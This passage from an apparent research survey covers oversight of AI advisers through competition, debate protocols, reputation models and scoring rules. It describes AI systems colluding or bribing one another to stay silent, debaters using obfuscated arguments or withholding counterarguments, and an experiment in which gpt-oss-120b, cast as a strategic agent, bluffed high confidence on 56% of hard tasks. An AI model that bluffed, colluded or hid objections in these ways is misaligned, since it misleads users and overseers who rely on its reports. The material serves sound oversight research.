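To prove the first result, suppose ε is zero and one AI switches to telling the doctor everything she needs to know. She would then choose the best treatment, whichever AI had switched. No AI gains by switching from the equilibrium, so each AI's payoff is at least as high in equilibrium as in the honest outcome. Apart from a constant, the doctor's payoff is a weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, so the equilibrium must be at least as good for her too. In the third result, the doctor would choose an AI that offered better advice than its rivals, and the rest of the argument is the same.

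The AIs have to respond to each other for this to work. Collina and colleagues give an example with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up to the judge's. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer arranges his evidence so that the judge acquits all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. A third of her verdicts are wrong, the same as if she had convicted everyone. If the prosecutor took account of the defence lawyer's plan, he would gain by revealing the truth, which would double the number of guilty people the judge convicts. Consulting several AI systems might therefore help less if their developers had never competed to influence the same user's decision.

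### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of AI judgments can match a person's preferences better than any single AI does. In the first test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, using a prompt that described an ordinary person with common sense. These scores stood in for the user's preferences. To simulate the misaligned AIs, they gave the same model 100 reworded prompts. In the second test, they simulated the AIs with 100 prompts for rating films and used average human ratings from the MovieLens dataset as the user's preferences.

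The best non-negative weighting of all 100 AIs had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single AI on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. The researchers chose the weights on one part of the data and measured the error on another. They got similar results with prompts that used more varied roles, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of different film genres.

The third test used real survey answers from the Pew Research Center and the opinions of nine language models. In each of four surveys, a weighted combination of the models again came consistently closer to a sampled person's answers than the best single model did.

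These results support the idea that a good combination often exists, but they don't establish that the theorems' condition holds. The first two tests varied the prompt rather than comparing models trained by different companies. All three measured average error, whereas the condition limits the largest error. An AI could match a user's views on almost every question and still mislead her on the few that matter most. Collina and colleagues also simulated markets of up to six AIs, using the version in which the user picks one. Her payoff never fell below the guaranteed minimum and tended to rise as more AIs joined, often with a large gain from the second. The simulations used small tables of payoffs, so they test the theory more than they show how real providers would behave.

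### Biases that every model shares

Drug companies' preferences for their own products cancel out, but a preference they all share does not. Suppose rest would give the patient in the table a benefit of 0.65, more than any drug, and every AI gets an extra 0.1 if the doctor prescribes any drug. If she is about to prescribe drug A, no AI gains by telling her that rest would be better, because company A's AI gets 1.0 from the prescription and the other two get 0.7, while each would get only 0.65 from rest. Adding more drug companies would not fix this, because they would share the preference for drugs.

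AI systems could acquire a shared bias from similar training data or methods. If every developer rewards its models for winning the approval of graders who overlook the same faults, all the models may learn to hide those faults. Asking a second model would then be like asking a second adviser with the same bias.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition might also hold because developers all aim for the user's preferences and miss in different directions. Their proof assumes that each AI's errors are independent of the others' and average out to zero. Even then, it can take many AIs to guarantee a close match. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires about 1,660 independent AIs for a 95% chance that the simple average of their payoffs is within 0.05 of the user's for every combination of action and state. Fewer might be enough in practice, but far fewer than 1,660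 companies train leading models.

If the errors are correlated, adding more AIs soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two AIs' errors, averaging 100 of them would cut the mean squared error by only about half, compared with 99% if the errors were independent. In the MovieLens test, the simple average of the 100 AIs was worse than the best single AI, which would be very unlikely if their errors were independent and centred on the truth. They were all versions of one model, so some shared error is unsurprising, and models from different companies might do better. The carefully chosen weights did much better than the simple average, but finding them required human ratings. In the theorems, competition removes the need to know the weights, but only if suitable weights exist.

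Collusion is a separate problem, because the proof considers only one AI switching at a time. If ε is zero and every AI has a positive weight, any outcome that is worse for the user than honest advice is also worse for at least one AI. The user's protection depends on that AI speaking up, which it may not do if the others can punish it or if one developer controls them all.

The others could also pay it to stay silent. In the original drug example, the bribe would have to exceed their gain, because the three AIs' total payoff rises and falls with the patient's benefit. With unequal weights, a bribe can be worthwhile. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and a lie lowers the first AI's payoff by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.3. The user loses 0.02, but if the second AI pays the first 0.2, both AIs end up 0.1 better off. AIs that share a bias may not need a deal, since each already prefers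 to keep quiet.

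## Two AI systems debating before a weaker judge

Competing AI providers protect a user only if their biases cancel out. In a debate between two AI systems, one wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training systems this way when the systems' work is too hard for people to judge unaided.

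Both debaters see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum because one debater's win is the other's loss. Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, since each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. Training rewards winning, which Irving and colleagues hope will teach the systems to be honest, so that they can later answer questions without a debate. They base this hope on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

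### Narrowing a dispute to one step

One example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and she has to split that half again.

| Range that Bob disputes | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
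|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | |

The judge only has to check whether each pair of counts adds up and, at the end, whether 9 is prime. Since 9 is 3 × 3, Alice loses. If she had given the true count each time, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. A range of a million numbers would take only about 20 splits, because the debate continues only into the half that Bob disputes.

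Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single system's finished answer can handle only problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a smaller class.

"AI safety via debate" reports a simple experiment in which the judge, a small image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who saw the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, and the one arguing for a wrong digit had to name it in advance. Without that commitment, the right digit won 74.4% of the time.

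### Why talk alone is not enough

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. In its model, one debater always argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and messages don't directly affect payoffs. The paper proves that in the worst equilibrium, which is babbling, the judge makes exactly as many errors as without the debate.

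They suggest that experiments in which debate helped had reached a better equilibrium. But if both debaters know the answer and nobody can check anything they say, no equilibrium helps the judge. Suppose Alice, who argues for "yes", won 80% of the time when the answer was yes and 30% when it was no. Then Bob must have a way of arguing that holds her to 30% whatever she says. He could argue the same way when the answer is yes, so she could not win 80% of the time. Her chance of winning must be the same in both cases, so the verdict does not depend on the truth.

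If the debaters can choose their answers, as Irving and colleagues intended, honesty can be an equilibrium even with mere talk. However, a judge who can't tell which of two conflicting answers is right can only pick a winner at random, so a liar does as well as an honest debater. Small details may then determine whether the debaters tell the truth. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who mainly want the judge to choose their answer but slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. The judge adds up the evidence without asking why the debaters selected it, and the true answer is slightly easier to support. With two possible answers, the debaters all tell the truth if their number is even and all give the false answer if it is odd. The side with more debaters wins, so the truth's small advantage matters only in a tie, which is impossible with an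 odd number.

The debate about primes works because the judge can check whether 9 is prime. Most of the debate is cheap talk, but it ends with a claim that Bob chooses and that Alice can't make true by arguing for it. If the judge got this last check right 90% of the time, Alice's false count would win only 10% of the time. At 50%, she would again lose nothing by lying. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, since two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) therefore raised the question of whether truth would still have an advantage when the debaters' statements were not easy to check.

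### An error that neither side can find

Bob also has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong. The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. If their computing power is limited, Alice can use an *obfuscated argument*, which has a flaw that neither debater can locate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose Alice claims that a thousand-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.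 If just one of the ten claims is false and he guesses, he has a 10% chance of picking it. After three such splits, his chance of having picked the false claim every time is one in a thousand.

The judge can't accept Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The problem also occurs outside number theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. An older protocol avoids them by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining every part of the code, so the debate would lose the advantage of examining only one part.

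### Estimating where the error might be

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and how these probabilities relate to each other. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error is larger.

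Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but says they can't all be true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Her obfuscation no longer helps her, because she would have to know more than Bob to exploit his ignorance.

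Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob can find probabilities that leave her almost nothing to gain on average, and that finding them takes computing effort comparable to hers. The claims must come in small groups, though, because the bound on Bob's effort is about 65,000 times as high for groups of ten as for groups of five.

An honest Alice can win only under two further assumptions. She must know whether each smaller claim she uses is true, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in those claims are unlikely to overturn the conclusion. For example, if each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, an argument with stability parameter 4 has at most a 4% chance of giving the wrong conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

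These assumptions have to hold for nearly every question. With a stability parameter of 4 and arguments five levels deep, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if each assumption fails for at most two or three questions in a million. The guarantee applies to an average over questions, at an equilibrium where Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, and the 2026 version corrects this.

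### Catching a lie by random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that makes honesty a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best for each debater whatever the other does. Bob again chooses the next claim, but he doesn't have to know which one is false. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a smaller claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

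For example, suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim by checking one of the 66 papers at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single false claim could be enough to change the result, and his chance may be as low as one in 50. The last column of the table assumes that the argument has three levels with the same structure.

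| What the conclusion needs | Claims that Alice says are true | Fewest that must be false if she is lying | Bob's chance of picking a false one | Average number of debates to catch her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers | 66 | 17 | 26% | 59 |
| Most of 99 papers | 50 | 1 | 2% | 125,000 |
| All of 99 claims | 99 | 1 | 1% | 970,000 |

With the first kind of argument, 174 debates would catch a lie with 95% probability, although the full argument contains 970,299 claims at the lowest level. The kind in the last row allows no such reduction in checking. Examples are a long mathematical proof, which a single false step invalidates, and the claim that none of a program's 99 parts has a security flaw.

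Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. If a random check finds a false claim with probability 1/ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions. A better protocol would have to exploit something about how people reach their judgments.

Their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, but it assumes the judge never gets the final claim wrong. Repeating the debate makes this assumption more important. If the judge made independent errors in 1% of the final checks, an honest Alice would have an 83% chance of losing at least one of 174 debates. A single loss wouldn't show that she had lied, so an overseer would have to compare how often honest and dishonest debaters lose. Even a correct verdict doesn't limit what else the transcript conveys to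 the judge, as Holland, Zhu and Xue showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

### Stories that the judge has not read

Most experiments use much looser debates, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who seems right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models read a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each model argued for a different answer over three rounds. The judge could not see the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

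They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single model that must defend the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

| What the judge had to go on | Correct, language models as judges | Correct, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

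In consultancy, human judges erred mainly because the model left out evidence. In 74% of their errors, they had failed to get the key evidence from a model defending the wrong answer. The model could quote selectively, and when it quoted no contrary passage, the judge couldn't tell whether one existed. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. Even so, in two thirds of the debate errors, the model defending the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

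Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model judged most convincing. As persuasiveness rose, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, which have a single adviser. This is encouraging for training on a judge's approval, since pressure to be persuasive seems to help the judge when an equally persuasive opponent can reply.

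The quotation tool probably explains much of this success. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence, because without it a model could make up a different story in which its answer was correct. This limit fits the argument about mere talk better than the idea that the debaters happened to find a good equilibrium.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but it did not beat giving the judge the text. On the other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model, debate helped little or not at all. This may be because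 the judge had to evaluate the reasoning without a tool to confirm the disputed step. Kenton and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that developers train models much more to answer questions than to judge debates.

They also consider consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people usually use AI in a similar way, questioning one model and deciding whether to accept its answer. But in ordinary use nobody assigns the model a wrong answer, so Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. A single adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

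Later results are less favourable to debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues tested whether pairs of models could find errors in another model's answers. For four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better of the two models working alone, on a 100-point measure that gives extra weight to finding every error. Debaters made up evidence and were overconfident, and extra rounds made the results worse. A cooperative version, which asked the models to add missing evidence and admit each other's good points, did better than competitive debate. But it also made debaters check quotations and look for flaws in their own claims, so cooperation may not explain all of the improvement.

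### Training debaters

None of these three experiments trained models through repeated debates, although the theorems describe the equilibrium that such training is supposed to reach. The models mostly followed prompts that told them to win, so a poor result may be weak evidence about models trained to anticipate a good opponent. Developers have used a related method on a large scale in mathematics. According to Li and colleagues, one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

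Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI researcher from sabotaging its work. Besides reliable human judgments and a solution to obfuscated arguments, the developer would need evidence that the debaters had not avoided good strategies during training. A debater might, for example, hold back a strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Since training can reward only the arguments a debater makes, this habit could persist, and the judge would see a normal debate with one objection missing. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to rule this out.

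## An AI that reports its own confidence and wants to be used again

Debate needs a second system that is able and willing to object. An overseer who uses a single system for many tasks can instead check its earlier reports against what happened afterwards. A false report that brings no immediate penalty may then lose the sender the overseer's trust later. How much honesty this produces depends on the reputation the sender wants.

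### An enemy who waits

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a receiver who has to decide whether to trust a sender whose motives he doesn't know. The sender becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Even an enemy therefore has a reason to be helpful until he can gain more by exploiting the receiver's trust.

Suppose an adviser reports twice on a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After each report, the receiver picks a number, loses the squared distance between it and the state, and then sees the state. He thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend who always tells the truth. Otherwise she is an enemy who gains whatever he loses. The second decision matters 20 times as much as the first.

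| Enemy's plan | Gain from the first decision | Gain from the second decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | 1 | 20 × 0.25 = 5 | 6 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | 0 | 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 | 7.2 |

If the enemy lies in her first report, the receiver finds out, ignores her next report and chooses 0.5. If she tells the truth first, he still thinks there is a 60% chance that she is a friend. When she then says "1" in state 0, he chooses 0.6 and loses more than he would have without her. The enemy therefore waits until the second report to lie. If the second decision mattered only five times as much as the first, she would lie at once, for a total of 2.25 instead of 1.8.

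The receiver benefits from the enemy's accurate first report but learns nothing from it about her motives, because a friend would have said the same. A long record of accurate reports on minor tasks is similarly weak evidence of how a system will report when much more is at stake.

### A friend who lies to look unbiased

Sobel assumed that the friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped this assumption and found that a concern for reputation can make a well-meaning adviser lie.

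One of his examples is an investor whose financial adviser may be trying to get rid of surplus stock. Suppose the asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's private information about it is right 75% of the time. The investor thinks she is equally likely to be good, meaning that she wants what is best for him, or biased, in which case she always says that the asset will do well. If he expects a good adviser to be honest, Bayes' rule gives these results:

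| Adviser's forecast | What the asset does | Investor's probability that she is good |
|---|---|---|
| It will do well | Does well | 43% |
| It will do well | Does badly | 20% |
| It will do badly | Either | 100% |

Recommending the asset lowers a good adviser's reputation from 50% even when she turns out to be right, because a biased adviser recommends it more often. She cares about her reputation because a better one gives her honest advice more influence later. If her information favours the asset, then under Morris's formulas with squared losses, lying makes the current decision worse by 0.222 and the next one better by 0.0186. So she will lie if the next decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the current one.

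The good adviser's lie also defeats its own purpose. If good advisers often warn against sound assets, a recommendation becomes even stronger evidence of bias, so biased advisers have less reason to make one. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the first report conveys nothing about the asset or the adviser. An AI system that really needs wider access to finish a task may be in a similar position if its overseer suspects that a misaligned system would always ask for it.

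Watching an adviser's record sometimes makes a biased adviser more honest, and it can help the receiver find out whether the adviser is biased. Morris finds that these benefits may or may not outweigh the information lost when good advisers lie. Good advisers have no reason to lie if they can later prove what they knew. If an adviser's information is never wrong, honesty can also be an equilibrium, because the receiver can treat any error as proof of bias. Good advisers have no reason to lie in Sobel's model either, because the enemy there wants the receiver to be wrong rather than to lean in a known direction, so the truth never looks suspicious.

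### Experts who want to look accurate

An adviser with no stake in the decision may still want to seem competent. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied an expert who cares only about how well informed she appears after an evaluator compares her report with the facts.

Suppose 95% of the changes to a program are sound, and a reviewer's check gives the right verdict 80% of the time. When the check indicates a fault, the probability of a fault rises from 5% to about 17%. The programmers would want to know this, but the reviewer still has an 83% chance of being right if she calls the change sound. She therefore always says "sound", and her reports carry no information. In this two-signal version of the model, honesty is an equilibrium only if the prior probability of a sound change is between 20% and 80%, so concern for reputation doesn't keep an expert honest when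 she is supposed to warn of something rare.

Letting the expert report on a finer scale would not make her fully honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, when signals vary continuously, an expert can reveal everything she knows only in special cases. In their main examples, she moves her report towards what people already expect, because an extreme forecast suggests poor information. Their *Professional Advice*, which uses a related model, finds that equilibrium allows at most two different messages, so the expert can credibly say which way her information points but not how strongly.

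A laboratory test partly supports the theory. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were always truthful.

### When a user should hand over a task

An AI agent that wants more work has to seem both honest and able. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that knows its chance of success on each task and reports it to the user as high or low. The user then either delegates the task or does it herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails, and she sees how well it does only when she delegates.

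In the paper's experiment, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.50 worth of effort, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.10. If the agent's chance of success is p, delegating gives her p − 0.10 on average and doing the task herself gives her 0.50, so she should delegate if p is above 0.60. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, so she would like to delegate only the easy ones.

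Some agents are honest and always report the truth. The rest are *strategic*, meaning they report whatever earns them the most in fees. In the second of the two rounds, a strategic agent no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it will always report high if that gets it the task. The table shows how the user should interpret a high report in that round if 50 of 100 tasks are easy.

| Share of honest agents | High reports on easy tasks | High reports on hard tasks | Chance of success after a high report | User's best choice |
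|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 35 | 56% | Does the task herself |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 62% | Delegates |
| 90% | 50 | 5 | 79% | Delegates |

### Why trust invites bluffing

Honest reporting in the first round can't be an equilibrium, even though the agent has a reputation to protect. If the user believed that every agent was honest in that round, she would attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and fail without losing her trust. The proof covers two rounds and excludes last-round equilibria that are worse for both sides than another available one.

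Whether the agent always bluffs depends on how much it values the next fee. Suppose the user thinks that the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic. She also thinks it equally likely to be able, so that 80% of its tasks are easy, or less able, so that only 20% are. If every strategic agent always reports high, one failure is enough to lose her trust. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight it puts on the next one. On a hard task, a bluff earns the current fee, plus the next one if the agent happens to succeed:

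δ + 0.15(1 − δ)

An agent that admits low confidence earns nothing now but is certain to earn the next fee, because only an honest agent would admit it. Admitting low confidence is therefore worth 1 − δ, and bluffing is worth more if δ is above about 0.46.

A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, because an admission would be too valuable if it always bluffed, and bluffing would carry no penalty if it were always honest. With these beliefs, the paper's formulas imply that the agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. Greater patience doesn't lower this rate, but it changes how often the user trusts the agent in the last round.

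If the user starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is able, she will keep trusting it after a failure. The agent's best response is then to bluff every time, however patient it is. Because a good reputation protects the agent from the consequences of lying, it can weaken the incentive to be honest that reputation was supposed to provide.

Under-reporting can also benefit an agent, because the user can't see it fail if she turns it away. This requires her to treat a low report as a better sign than a high one, which is possible only if she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. Suppose she thinks 30% are honest and 70% are able. In one equilibrium, strategic agents call all their easy tasks hard and 58% of their hard tasks easy. The chance of success is then 61% after a low report and 53% after a high one, so she delegates only after a low report. A strategic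 agent with an easy task reports low to get the work, while one with a hard task may report high so that she turns it away and never sees it fail.

### What a language model reported

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent. In the prompt, they described the payoffs, the user's current beliefs about the agent and whether the chance of success was 0.85 or 0.15. They told the model that it was a strategic agent of high ability and should maximise its total payoff. It earned 0.10 for each round in which the user delegated, weighted by round. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down what it expected to earn in each round from either choice. The researchers collected 3,999 valid answers across 100 combinations of beliefs and weights.

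The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. It reported its confidence correctly on 98% of the easy tasks, so nearly all the false reports overstated its confidence. Since the prompt supplied the exact probability of success, poor self-knowledge can't explain the false reports.

The model did not always bluff in the cases where theory predicts it would. At the highest weight on the current fee, it bluffed in 72% of them. It seems to have underestimated the user's trust. Its average estimate of the chance that she would act on a high report was 68% in cases where she was certain to do so. It also expected less than half of the next fee when its reputation was safe whatever happened. A model that predicted the user better might therefore bluff more.

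As in the one-shot adviser games, the model may have been playing the role it was given. The prompt stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, so the 56% is weak evidence of how often the model would overstate its confidence unprompted. The rate also varied with the wording, from 62% to 86% across four other versions of the prompt.

To make the test more realistic, the researchers used multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark. The model had to judge its own chance of being right and could report any confidence from 0 to 1. It answered each question both with no mention of a game and as the agent in the first round of a game. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

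| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers that were correct | 73% | 67% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

The model was already overconfident, and the game widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from about 10 points to 19. Most of the increase came from less accurate answers, which the researchers couldn't explain, so incentives to exaggerate account for only part of it. It is clearer that the game made the reports less informative. More than half claimed complete certainty, and a confident report was a much weaker sign that the answer was right.

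### What the bluffs cost the user

A user gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task, but loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are easy and every agent is strategic. The agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, and they bluff by reporting it on 56% of hard ones. A user who believes the reports gains 12.5 on the 50 easy tasks and loses 12.6 on the 28 bluffs, so she would do slightly better without the agent.

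Even if she knew the bluffing rate, the reports would no longer separate the easy tasks from the hard ones well enough to help her. The chance of success after a high report is 59.9%, just below her threshold, so she would do every task herself and gain nothing.

Arghal and colleagues made a similar calculation for all 100 combinations, with honest agents in the mix and every strategic agent bluffing in the last round. Under the model's reporting rule, a user who believed the reports lost 68% of the gains that an honest agent would have given her. About 71% of this loss came from information that even a user who knew the rule could not recover. More capable agents did less harm because they had fewer hard tasks to bluff about. When every agent was strategic, the loss was 562% of the possible gains if no agents were able and 36% if all were. These figures come from a calculation that assumes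 a perfectly Bayesian user, not from data on people.

Feedback and scoring can make people more careful. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study by Doula and co-authors with 180 participants, in which feedback after every item and a score for the user roughly halved blind acceptance of an AI's wrong recommendations. But the user in the Confidence Game gets no feedback on the tasks she keeps, and caution alone can't supply information that the reports don't contain.

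### Paying for accurate forecasts

Another remedy is to reward the agent for accurate probabilities. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what she really believes. The best-known example is the quadratic rule. If she reports a probability r, she loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected loss is

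p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't change p(1 − p), so she does best by setting r equal to p. For example, an agent with a 0.15 chance of success loses 0.1275 on average if it reports 0.15, and 0.6175 if it reports 0.85.

Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. Suppose the forecaster's penalty is the absolute difference between her report and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 0.15, her expected penalty is 0.255 if she reports 0.15 but only 0.15 if she reports 0. To minimise her penalty, she would therefore claim to be certain of failure.

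According to Arghal and colleagues, earlier research shows that the guarantee can fail when the forecaster cares about the decision. Suppose an agent faces the quadratic penalty but also earns 0.10 if it reports at least 0.60 and gets the task. Suppose also that someone always finds out whether it would have succeeded. If its true chance of success is 0.15, claiming 0.60 adds 0.2025 to its expected penalty, which is more than the reward, so it tells the truth. If its true chance is 0.50, the same claim adds only 0.01, so it exaggerates, as would any agent with a chance between about 0.28 and 0.60. If the penalty were 100 times as large, only agents between about 0.57 and 0.60 would exaggerate, but no finite penalty would stop those just below 0.60.

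The guarantee can also fail when the forecast determines which outcome people see, even if the forecaster doesn't care about the decision. Suppose a manager tries whichever of two plans has the higher forecast and scores the forecaster only on that plan. Plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B a 10% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the manager tries A and her expected loss is 0.24. If she reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the manager tries B and her expected loss is 0.09. She has steered him to the worse plan because its failure is easier to predict. Scoring both forecasts would solve the problem, but nobody can see how the rejected plan would have turned out.

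The user in the Confidence Game cannot score or pay the agent according to results. If she could, she might replace the fixed fee with a payment of 0.10 for success and a charge of 0.15 for failure. In a single round, the agent would expect to earn 0.25p − 0.15, so it would want the task only if p, its chance of success, was above 0.60, which is exactly when she wants to delegate. This works only if she knows everything the agent gains from being used. If the agent also valued getting the task at 0.15 for some reason of its own, it would again want every task, however likely it was to fail.

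## An adviser that may be aligned or misaligned

An overseer may not even know whether an AI system is trying to help him. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin 2026) models this problem. With a known probability, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and may say anything. The receiver plans for the most harmful reports a misaligned adviser could make. Dworczak and Smolin assume only that the user can't rule out any behaviour by a misaligned AI, not that it would try to hurt him. In Crawford and Sobel's game, by contrast, the receiver knows exactly how the sender is biased.

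### Taking moderate reports at face value

In the main example, a doctor decides whether to send a patient for further testing. Half of all patients are sick. An AI system reads the X-ray and reports a probability that the patient is sick, and the doctor has her own information from an interview. Testing a healthy patient is as bad as failing to test a sick one, so she orders the testing if she thinks the patient is more likely sick than not. The AI's honest probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

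Dworczak and Smolin prove that the doctor's best rule is to set a *trust region*, a range of reports that she takes at face value. She treats any report outside the range as if it were at the nearest edge. If α is the probability that the AI is aligned, and α is above one half, then

lower edge = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

and the upper edge is 1 minus the lower one. The last column of the table shows what she concludes when the AI reports 99% for a patient whom her own information makes only 20% likely to be sick.

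| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports she takes at face value | What a report of 99% counts as | Her estimate for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 55% | 24% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 64% | 31% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 76% | 44% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 92% | 74% |
| 100% | All | 99% | 96% |

She orders further testing for this patient only if the chance of alignment is above about 93%.

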